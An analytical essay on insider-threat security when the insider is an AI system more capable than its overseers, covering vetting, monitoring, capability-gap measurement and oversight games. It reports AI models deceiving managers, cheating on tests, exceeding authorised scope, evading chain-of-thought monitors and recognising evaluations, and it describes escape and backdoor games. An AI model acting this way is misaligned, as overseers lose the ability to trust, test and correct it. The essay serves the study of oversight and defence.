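# Insider-threat methods when the insider is more capable than the security team

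## What insider-threat programmes do and whom they were designed for

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation has given access will use it to harm the organisation, through theft, fraud, sabotage, leaking, espionage or violence. Both companies and governments face this threat. They usually respond with an insider-threat programme, in which they check people before taking them on, monitor what they do afterwards, have colleagues inspect sensitive work, and divide dangerous powers among several people. Security practitioners developed these methods for human staff. Since 2025, a few of them and some AI safety researchers have proposed applying the methods to AI systems that work inside organisations. However, an AI system may become better than the people monitoring it at the skills that determine whether they catch it, which happens only occasionally with human staff.

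Official definitions of an insider are broad. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), which open with a US presidential order of that year and add a policy of 2012, define an insider as "any person with authorized access" to government resources, and they count careless harm along with deliberate harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency goes further: CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* includes people who had access in the past. Others keep the word for the guilty. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. (Paul Martin once headed the British government's protective-security agency; Sarah Mercer works on AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute.)

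The wider sense is more useful for planning because an organisation has to decide what to do about everyone with access before it knows who will misuse that access. In this sense, an insider is any person or AI system with legitimate access that could use it to harm the organisation that granted it. The subject is the insider under scrutiny, whether guilty or not. The overseer is the combination of people, tools and records used to monitor the subject.

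### Why fixed barriers are not enough

Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders because their work depends on the access that makes them dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains the difference in *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025) by comparing how a large internet company treats its users and its engineers. Facebook has to ensure that no user can open a stranger's private messages by typing something into a post. It does this with code that restricts what any user can do, so no employee has to read and judge the post. Shlegeris calls this "security from outsiders".

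Some engineers can access the machines that hold user data, and others write code that will later run there, so a barrier strict enough to rule out harm would also keep them from doing their jobs. The company therefore relies on engineers to check each other. A second engineer reviews code before it reaches sensitive data, and several must agree before anyone runs a dangerous command.

The company has some advantages over its engineers that it lacks over its users. There are far fewer engineers, and they can't keep trying attacks until one works, because the company can dismiss or prosecute anyone it catches. Shlegeris also grants that security against engineers and security against users overlap. Firms build tools that confine engineers, for most of their work, to known-safe actions, and they pay security staff to investigate odd events in case a hacker has got past the barriers. But work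 that falls outside the known-safe actions still needs somebody's judgement, and insiders are well placed to get round it. Martin and Mercer point out that insiders understand the organisation's security arrangements and may have authority over colleagues.

### The measures

Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures come before the organisation grants access, and in-trust measures come after. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both. Steve Kelly, who spent about 22 years at the FBI, makes a similar before-and-during distinction in *Control & Computer Security*, a fireside chat with Shlegeris. He adds a phase for after something has gone wrong, when the organisation needs a plan for crisis and recovery.

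Vetting belongs to the first group. The organisation examines a person's past to judge whether to trust them, using identity documents, criminal and employment records, debts and associates. For a US security clearance, investigators sometimes go back to the applicant's eighteenth year and interview neighbours. Vetting can be wrong or go out of date. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders became harmful only after they joined. Kelly writes that an employee who was trustworthy on the first day may later run into money trouble or come to resent the organisation.

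Monitoring means watching how people behave after they are given access. The American standards of 2012 call for automated triggers that flag unusual activity on classified networks. Analysts then read the alerts alongside what the employer knows about the person's foreign travel, finances and, where it applies, polygraph results. Colleagues also do some of the monitoring, since every employee with a clearance has to take annual training in what to report.

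In review, someone other than the author examines the work itself before the organisation relies on it, as with the engineers' code. Least privilege limits access to what each task requires. In Kelly's example, a person on one project can't also open the personnel files. Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that no insider can complete it alone, as with the engineers' joint approval of dangerous commands. An IT administrator who replied to Shlegeris's post gave another example, in which the staff who run most of a firm's systems can't access the system that logs their actions.

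Deterrence tries to influence the intentions of would-be insiders. Martin and Mercer describe its aim as making them feel vulnerable to detection. The American standards require banners on government networks warning users that they are being monitored and that monitoring can lead to criminal action against them. Whatever their legal purpose, these banners presumably deter some people.

These measures are inconvenient, and the inconvenience weakens them. Kelly, who never worked from home during the pandemic and could not take his phone into the office, describes security as "one over convenience". Shlegeris observes in the same conversation that staff constantly press for wider permissions so that they can do their jobs better. These routine requests make a malicious one harder to spot.

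### How the American programmes arose

In 2010 WikiLeaks published classified US files received from Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst serving in Iraq. The official paper *Near-term Measures to Reduce the Risk of High-Impact Unauthorized Disclosures* records that President Obama responded with Executive Order 13587, signed on 7 October 2011. The order required every agency that operates or uses classified networks to put a senior official in charge and set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created what became the National Insider Threat Task Force, under the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write standards binding the whole executive branch. The standards came out in November 2012.

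Agencies were still implementing the reforms when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, made his disclosures in 2013. Snowden's files included material from more tightly held compartments above the secret level at which Manning's were classified, and Kelly calls the breach massively damaging. He recalls that many agencies had their own efforts to find insiders at the time, but these were not uniform, and some small agencies used classified reports without helping to collect them. The reforms aimed to give each agency someone whose job was to assume that an insider was present and search for them.

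The programmes took years to build. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) claimed "considerable progress". Yet when the Task Force drew up a more ambitious framework in 2017 and 2018, it assumed that many agencies had not yet fully met the minimum standards of 2012, according to its published answers to common questions, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center reprints.

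Even full compliance would not have shown that the programmes catch insiders. Shlegeris asked Kelly whether the US government does this well or badly. Kelly wondered how it compared with other countries and with companies, and said, "I don't think anybody actually knows the answer." About four million people hold US clearances and only a few incidents reach the news, which might mean that there are few malicious insiders or that few of them are found. Martin and Mercer suspect that organisations underestimate the problem because the most capable insiders may never be found.

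Airport managers can test their screeners by sending a hidden weapon through a checkpoint, but an employer can't easily test whether a member of staff would betray them. Kelly explains that a sting operation is expensive and risks inducing someone to commit an offence they would not otherwise have committed, and that investigators need grounds for suspicion before they start one. He thinks it would be highly unusual to try to buy secrets from an employee picked at random.

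Martin and Mercer more bluntly call the field's evidence base "flimsy". In an earlier commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, they wrote that many of its customs have little solid basis in evidence. If they and Kelly are right, there is no reliable success rate for insider-threat methods against ordinary human insiders, and so no baseline for estimating how much worse the methods would do against more capable insiders.

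### AI systems as insiders

Martin and Mercer's definition of an insider covers AI systems if "person" is replaced with "entity". One definition in the *insider* glossary entry of NIST, the US standards institute, already uses "entity". Insider-threat measures are harder to apply to AI systems than the definition is. Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual background checks maps directly on to an AI system, and they look for analogies instead.

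| For a person | Nearest counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| CV | Model card: the developer's summary of a model's purpose and test results |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a public body might one day keep |
| Nationality | The place where developers designed and trained the system |
| Criminal associates, debts, suspicious travel | No direct equivalent; perhaps the training data, or the values that developers instil afterwards |
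| Psychological assessment | Personality tests for models, with patchy results so far |
| Monitoring at work | Similar tools for spotting unusual behaviour |
| Colleagues who notice something wrong | Models from other vendors that check the system's outputs |
| Deterrence | Warnings to outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI system |

In the last row, the party to deter is a foreign state or another outside actor. Martin and Mercer suggest no way to deter the AI system itself, and they think it is unclear whether anyone could hold such a system accountable in a meaningful sense.

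Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, because such systems take in more information and may have trained on every known insider case. This is a forecast, and they had only minor incidents to draw on in early 2025. In one, a robot led twelve others out of a Shanghai showroom. In another, a language model in a test traded shares on an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager. Martin and Mercer say that neither case necessarily involved a human-like intention to deceive.

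*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) was written when AI was more widely deployed. It is a June 2026 memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. By then the US military was running AI models on classified networks, and its general AI platform had more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models had leaked information, sabotaged tasks and lied about what they were doing. The memorandum cautions that models may not repeat behaviour from a contrived test in deployment, but it argues that an AI model now meets both parts of the usual definition of an insider threat, authorised access and the capacity to do harm with it. It adds that most official frameworks still refer to "a person" and so may not cover AI models.

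That gap has not closed. CISA revised its guide for employers on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (2026) reports that the new AI material concerns the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the guide does not yet cover the risk from AI systems themselves.

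Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of each model in the setting where it will work, continuous monitoring, and control measures to prevent harm from a model that gets past the first two. They call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is fair as a claim about damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaked it, but it doesn't follow that the same measures will catch both human and AI insiders. The memorandum also credits the US government with dealing successfully with its human insiders, which is hard to reconcile with Kelly's answer.

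In the 2025 post, Shlegeris worries that AI companies have picked the wrong model of the problem. He writes that their security staff tend to imagine future AI engineers as outsiders who work through small, locked-down interfaces, but he guesses that these systems will need the same wide access as human engineers to be useful. The company would then face the hard part of each problem, with access too broad for fixed barriers and more potential adversaries than staff to watch them. He says he is unsure about this, and some readers disagreed. One thought a firm could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. Another pointed out that an AI system can ask permission for every small task without the tedium that would make a person quit. Others expected commercial pressure to lead companies to grant wide access. None of them had data. The answer matters because narrower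 access lets fixed barriers do more and reduces the need for anyone to judge what the system has done.

Apollo's last recommendation is essentially what researchers call AI control, which means safety measures meant to hold even if the AI system is trying to defeat them. Alignment, by contrast, means trying to give a system the goals its developers intend. In his conversation with Kelly, Shlegeris compares choosing between the two to a security service choosing between vetting people on the way in and controlling them once they are inside. Researchers who propose AI control generally limit their claims to early transformative AI, the first systems that can greatly speed up research but are not yet far beyond human experts.

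The American insider-threat standards of 2012 do not specify how skilled an insider they are meant to catch. Specifying this was hardly necessary when the analyst reading the alerts and the employee who set them off were both human, and often had similar training. If the insider is much more capable, the analyst may not understand what an alert means, and a reviewer may not follow the work well enough to find the flaw in it. Other measures, such as denying an account access to a file, may depend less on the overseer's ability. It therefore matters which measures assume an insider of about human ability.

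## What a capability gap is and how its effect on oversight has been measured

The capability gap is how far the insider exceeds the overseer at the skills that decide whether the overseer catches misconduct. The overseer includes all the people, tools and records involved in oversight, so the gap may be much smaller than a comparison between two individuals would suggest. A database engineer may understand her company's database far better than anyone on the security team. But if each of her queries goes into a log that she can't alter, and software compares the log with what her project needs, her expertise gives her less of an advantage than it would against an analyst working from memory. The gap would widen if she moved to a firm that kept no logs, even if her skills stayed the same.

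The gap can also be negative, as when a clerk with few computer skills works under a well-equipped security team.

### The skills that make up the gap

A subject may be more skilled than the overseer in some relevant areas and less skilled in others. The most familiar of these areas is expertise in the work itself, since most managers have at some point approved work they could not have done themselves.

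Many experts are bad at concealment, which is a separate skill. Researchers have begun to measure something close to it in AI systems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In a safety document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that this kind of monitoring has little value left where it matters, or soon will have little. He allows that, for now, monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

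A model that can do more without written reasoning also gives the overseer less to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that GPT-6 Astra, with no written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in their set of tasks. It concerns how much a model could think through unseen, not whether the model wants to hide something or is good at hiding it.

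A subject who knows the controls can make better use of every other skill. The closest thing to this knowledge that AI researchers measure is evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz thinks the earlier model already had a great deal of it. An overseer who tests such a model mainly learns how it behaves when it knows it is being watched.

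An overseer who could understand any single piece of work can still be unable to keep up with its speed and volume. Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), reports that in October each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times the figure for May. At peak times, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once. Checking work is usually quicker than doing it, but the researchers' working hours presumably did not increase to match the growth in agent activity.

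Persuasion lets an insider talk a colleague out of an objection or a manager into granting wider access, so it can weaken oversight as well as evade it. Coordination lets several insiders follow one plan, which helps them most against controls that depend on insiders acting independently.

### Access and intent

A subject with a large capability gap may have very little access. A junior administrator who holds the master password can do more damage than a brilliant researcher with a read-only account. Capability and access affect each other, because a capable subject may find it easier to obtain more access, and wide access gives it more places to use its skills. But an organisation can change access by editing a list of permissions, whereas it can reduce the gap only by employing less capable insiders or building a better overseer.

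Greater ability also does not imply bad intent. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the scope it was given. OpenAI designed the test after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

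This is the developer's own result on its own test, and it appears in a product launch. If Mowshowitz is right about how readily GPT-6 Astra recognises tests, some of the improvement may come from the model detecting the test's purpose. Still, the result shows that measured behaviour does not have to get worse as ability rises. It also suggests that the further a subject is ahead of its overseer, the less the overseer can learn about its intentions by watching it.

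### Why there is no single "human level"

Human parity means that a subject is about as able as the people overseeing it. This shorthand is usable for human staff because people's skills tend to come in familiar combinations. For example, someone who can run a data centre can normally also plan a week's work and tell when a colleague is annoyed. AI models have less familiar combinations of abilities, and even models of similar overall strength differ in what they are good at.

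Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It scores a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 against 167 for Claude Fable 5.1. If a company used Claude Fable 5.1 to inspect code written by GPT-6 Astra, the overseer would therefore be weaker overall than the model it was checking, but slightly stronger at software engineering.

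The best-known comparison between models and people comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date, also gives an 80% horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time.

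The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's first estimates were about fourteen and a half hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. An insider who expects a single failure to lead to exposure would care more about the shorter horizon, or about one at 99%, while one who can fail quietly and try again would care more about the longer horizon. So even on one kind of task, whether a model is "ahead of people" depends on how reliable the misconduct requires it to be.

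The estimates are also uncertain. By April, METR's 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's upper limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The estimates also depend on which tasks are chosen. When METR (2026) reassessed older models with a revised set in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

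GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the test tasks, and METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three robust. This makes it hard to base security rules on the size of the capability gap, since a model's behaviour during testing can distort the measurement.

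In an update of 20 November 2026, METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

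One reason for the difference is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easier when a computer can check the answer. Misconduct seems to involve both tasks where success is usually obvious at once, such as getting into a restricted system, and tasks that take judgement, such as guessing what a wary colleague would find odd. A model might be far ahead at the first kind and still clumsy at the second.

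OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measures how the company's agents perform on its own research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a model's training, but in only 25% of assignments to write the software that runs finished models. They succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

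A model that reportedly manages week-long tasks in METR's tests belongs to a family of agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's half-day tasks. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because test designers favour tidy tasks that a machine can score. The criticism of the tasks is reasonable, but OpenAI's success rates are also biased. The company warns that researchers have changed which tasks they give the agents, so part of the improvement since March may not reflect better models. The rates could also understate progress if researchers give better models harder work.

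Published tests may also understate the ability of the insiders that matter most. METR's update covers public models. In a separate investigation of Anthropic, METR attributed most of a near-doubling in the company's rate of progress to AI. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this AI consisted of internal models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders would learn about a capability gap inside such a company late, if at all.

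Uneven skills can help either the subject or the overseer. Serious misconduct usually takes several skills in succession, and the subject may give itself away at whichever it does worst. But the overseer has to cover every route, including one that depends only on what the subject does best. A general capability score can't establish which effect is larger, so oversight has to be measured directly, with stronger and weaker systems in each role.

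### Rating overseers and subjects

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how a capability gap affects scalable oversight, the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. The researchers represented oversight as a set of games between two language models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. The researchers ran every available pairing and recorded how often each Guard won.

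They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. In each game a model receives one rating for how well it plays Guard and another for how well it plays Houdini. The chance that a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The Guard's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the ratings. If the ratings are equal, the power of ten is 10^0, or 1, and the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 200 points ahead, the power is 10^0.5, or about 3.16, and the Guard's chance is 1 in 4.16, or 24.0%. At 400 points, the power is 10 and the chance is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the Guard by ten, so at 800 points it wins about once in a hundred games.

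The decline is smooth, with no rating difference at which the Guard suddenly becomes useless. The smoothness comes from the formula, which the researchers chose before they had any results, so it isn't evidence that real oversight declines gradually.

### From general ability to skill in a game

The ratings in the formula describe skill at one particular game. To connect them with general ability, the team used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Their hypothesis was that skill at a game (E) depends on general ability (g) in three stretches:

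| General ability | Skill at the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below a minimum, g₁ | Constant at a low level, E₁ | A toddler loses every game of chess |
| Between g₁ and g₂ | E₁ + α(g − g₁), a straight line | Better players win more often |
| Above g₂ | Constant at a high level, E₂ | Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw |

The slope α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁) is the number of points of skill at the game that a model gains for each point of general ability.

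Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Each model wrote a program to play for it. The ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose among stronger ones, and levelled off once models found the perfect strategy. Some of the weaker models did not fit this pattern well, perhaps because Chatbot Arena partly rewards answers that people like. In the later games, the team used a statistical criterion to decide whether the data justified a plateau at either end or only a straight line.

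The effect of a gap in general ability depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched at a game, and the Houdini then gains 400 points in general ability. If its slope is 1, it also gains 400 points at the game, and the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 9.1%. If its slope is 0.5, it gains 200 points at the game, and the Guard's chance falls to 24.0%. If the Houdini was already on its upper plateau, it gains nothing at the game, and the Guard's chance stays at 50%. These figures illustrate the formula and are not results from the study. If an insider had already reached this plateau against a security measure, the measure would stay as effective however capable the insider became.

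### Four games

The main experiments used four games that resemble parts of oversight more closely:

| Game | What happens | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden adversary | Both sides improve, the villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models arguing for opposite answers | Judges improve; debaters stay level |
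| Backdoor Code | One model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program | Both sides improve, the model hiding the fault much faster |
| Wargames | A model tries to escape a fictional company's control and a monitor tries to stop it, while a narrator decides the outcome | Monitors improve; escaping models stay mostly level |

The results differ in direction as well as size. Backdoor Code is the worrying case, because greater ability helps the attacker much more than it helps the Guard. Engels and colleagues advise designers to look for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from greater ability than the attacker does.

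Of the skills that make up the capability gap, expertise in the work produced the steep slope in Backdoor Code, and there was no sign that concealment improved with it. To win, the Houdini had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, contained a working fault, and got past the Guard. More capable models won more often because more of their faulty programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those by more capable models were no more likely to deceive the Guard.

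The flat lines also need careful interpretation. In Debate, a stronger debater faces an opponent arguing just as hard for the other answer, so it makes sense that extra persuasive skill brings little advantage. This is encouraging as long as the debaters really oppose each other. The researchers note that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, which their experiment did not test. The pattern also varied across the four question sets, and on one of them judges hardly improved either.

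In Wargames, the narrator was always the same model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it judged stories about escape rather than actual escape attempts. The team changed the rules to see whether more capable Houdinis would start to do better, but they did not. This may be because models of different strength tended to use similar strategies. The narrator, a fairly weak model, may also have been unable to tell a good plan from an excellent one, although the researchers do not suggest this.

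### Chains of overseers

A weak overseer that can't manage a much stronger system might manage a slightly stronger one. Once people had reason to trust that second system, it could oversee a third that was stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles an organisation having its vetted staff vet newcomers, except that each newcomer is more capable than the person vetting them.

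Their model divides the difference in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into n equal steps. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the chances at each step multiplied together. Where both sides have a slope of 1, this comes to

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − A + A/n) / 400)]^(−n)

Here A is the difference in general ability and D is the difference in skill at the game, both measured from the first Guard to the final Houdini.

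If general ability differs by 400 points in a game where equally able players are evenly matched, D is also 400, and the Guard has a 9.1% chance of winning in one step. Using two steps of 200 points each lowers that chance to 5.8% (24.0% times 24.0%). Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when A and D are equal.

If a game favours the Guard by 400 points between equally able players, D is 0 and the Guard has a 50% chance of winning in one step. With two steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76.0% of the time, so the chance that both win is 57.7%. With three steps, the chance of success falls to 55.7%, because the risk of an extra failure outweighs the benefit of smaller steps. When the difference in general ability is large and the game strongly favours the Guard, a chain can help much more, in some cases raising the chance of success from about 5% to about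 95%. Nesting therefore adds to an advantage that the overseer already has at equal ability, but can't create one.

For each of the four games, the team calculated the best result that any chain of up to 20 steps could achieve when the final Houdini is 400 general points above the first Guard. The estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Wargames figure is close to the earlier 9.1% only by coincidence, because the 9.1% is for a gap of 400 points in skill at a game. These four estimates are for a gap of 400 points in general ability, which translates into skill at a different rate in each game. In Wargames, the escaping models hardly benefit from being more able, so the low figure must come mostly from how badly weak monitors play.

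Even if oversight usually succeeds, the chance of avoiding failure altogether falls as the contest is repeated. Engels and colleagues consider the case in which any failure means permanent loss of control. With a 10% risk each round, the chance of having avoided failure is only 48% after seven rounds. They hope that applying their method in more realistic settings will eventually yield an estimate of the risk of losing control of a superintelligent system.

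### How much the numbers can bear

The estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations beyond the data. The experiments took place between February and April 2025 and used 14 models, whose Chatbot Arena scores ranged from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, a difference of 274 points. To reach 400, the team extended the fitted lines and assumed that neither side would plateau, although their own theory suggests that plateaus eventually occur. In Backdoor Code, they forecast a 10.0% success rate for the overseer but observed nothing close to it, since even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half the time against the weakest Guards.

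Ranking the four percentages by size is a poor guide to which form of oversight holds up best, because the chance of winning by luck differs between the games. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure but arguably the worst result, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other three games, a Guard that acted at random would almost never win, so the villagers' 13.5% in Mafia is better than chance.

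These games differ from an organisation with an insider in other ways too. The Houdinis misbehaved because their instructions told them to, and a model with aims of its own might be more or less persistent. The villagers in Mafia know that there is exactly one adversary among them, whereas a security team generally doesn't know whether it has any. The faults in Backdoor Code were in short programs and were often obvious to people, while real attacks can involve many files. The researchers acknowledge most of this and describe the work as a first small step. They also warn that the links of a real chain may depend on one another, so multiplying their separate chances could give the wrong answer.

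The finding that the slope depends on the task seems likely to carry over to other settings. Across the same 274-point range of models, more capable attackers did much better in one game but barely better in two others, so there is no general gap at which oversight fails. An organisation would need a separate estimate for each of its controls, using subjects and overseers like its own.

It would also need an overseer with more resources and powers. The Guards in all four games were language models that read text and then judged or replied to it. They had no logs built up over months and no colleagues in other departments to consult, and outside Wargames they could not restrict the Houdini's access. These may be the parts of oversight that depend least on the overseer's intelligence, and the study does not show how much they would have flattened the slopes.

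## Vetting: judging a subject before giving it access

In vetting, the overseer uses what a subject has done, said or scored so far to predict how it will behave once it has access. With people, the evidence comes from records, interviews and sometimes a polygraph, which charts heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The overseer may misread this evidence, or may read it correctly but learn little about the conduct that matters. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review by the US National Research Council, gives the example of an examiner who correctly concludes that an applicant is lying about past illegal drug use but still does not know whether this makes the applicant more likely to spy.

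### Signs that are costly to fake

A sign of trustworthiness is useful only if untrustworthy subjects show it less often than trustworthy ones. Usually this is because producing the sign would be more expensive, difficult or risky for untrustworthy subjects. Economists call such a sign a costly signal.

In the late 1980s, two CIA employees who had worked on Soviet operations were spending more than their salaries could explain. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) records that the CIA investigated one of them from 1988, and that this employee could show the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The other was Aldrich Ames, who had been selling secrets to Moscow since 1985. He let colleagues believe that his wife came from a rich Colombian family, and nobody seems to have checked this for some time, according to the Los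 Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. Anyone can claim to have rich in-laws, so the claim alone should not have reassured the CIA. Ames would have found it much harder than his colleague to produce proof of an inheritance.

Suppose that access is worth 100 units of effort to any applicant, and that producing a sign of trustworthiness takes a trustworthy applicant 20 units and an untrustworthy one 150. Only trustworthy applicants will produce it. If greater skill cuts the untrustworthy applicant's effort to 60, both kinds will produce the sign, and the overseer can no longer use it to tell them apart. The overseer can respond by asking for more. If doubling the requirement doubles the effort for both, they need 40 and 120 units, and again only trustworthy applicants will produce the sign. But if skill cuts the untrustworthy applicant's effort at the original requirement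 to 20, no requirement can keep out untrustworthy applicants without keeping out trustworthy ones too.

Greater ability mostly makes it easier for a subject to produce signs of trustworthiness through its own performance, such as a good interview or a consistent life story. Ability may even make a subject seem honest. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which pools many experiments, reports that people strongly associate deception with impressions of incompetence, with a correlation of 0.59. Ability helps less with signs that depend on time or on other people. A brilliant applicant still needs ten years to build a ten-year credit history, unless they can corrupt the records.

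### Catching lies at human parity

People are bad at telling when others of roughly their own ability are lying. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

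Hiring gifted interviewers probably wouldn't help much. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which most individual judges scored close to the average. The best reached about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had all guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

The polygraph does better than this, at least in experiments. The National Research Council measured its accuracy using 57 studies, all about a specific incident and most about a mock crime. Examiners could tell liars from truth-tellers at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the subjects had no training in defeating the test. But in staff screening there is usually no incident to ask about. The examiner asks something general, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person,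 and the employee may not be sure what counts as a yes. The committee thought accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower, and called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

Its worked example shows why even a fairly accurate test would disappoint. It imagines 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test, and it equals the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. The median in the research was 0.86, and the committee did not expect agencies to achieve 0.90 in practice. The agency can choose how much suspicion counts as a fail:

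| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To keep false alarms low | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the stricter setting, the agency has to find 8 spies among the 1,606 people who failed, so each person who failed has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy. With the more lenient setting, that chance is about 1 in 20, but 8 spies keep their access.

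The main cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of employees who are in fact spies. If b is the base rate, s the share of spies who fail the test and f the share of loyal employees who fail it, then

chance that someone who fails is a spy = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

On the stricter setting, s is 80%, f is about 16% and b is 0.1%, which gives 0.5%. If police gave the same test to suspects, half of whom were guilty, b would be 50% and the result would be 83%. This is why a polygraph can be somewhat useful in a criminal investigation but is nearly useless for finding spies among staff.

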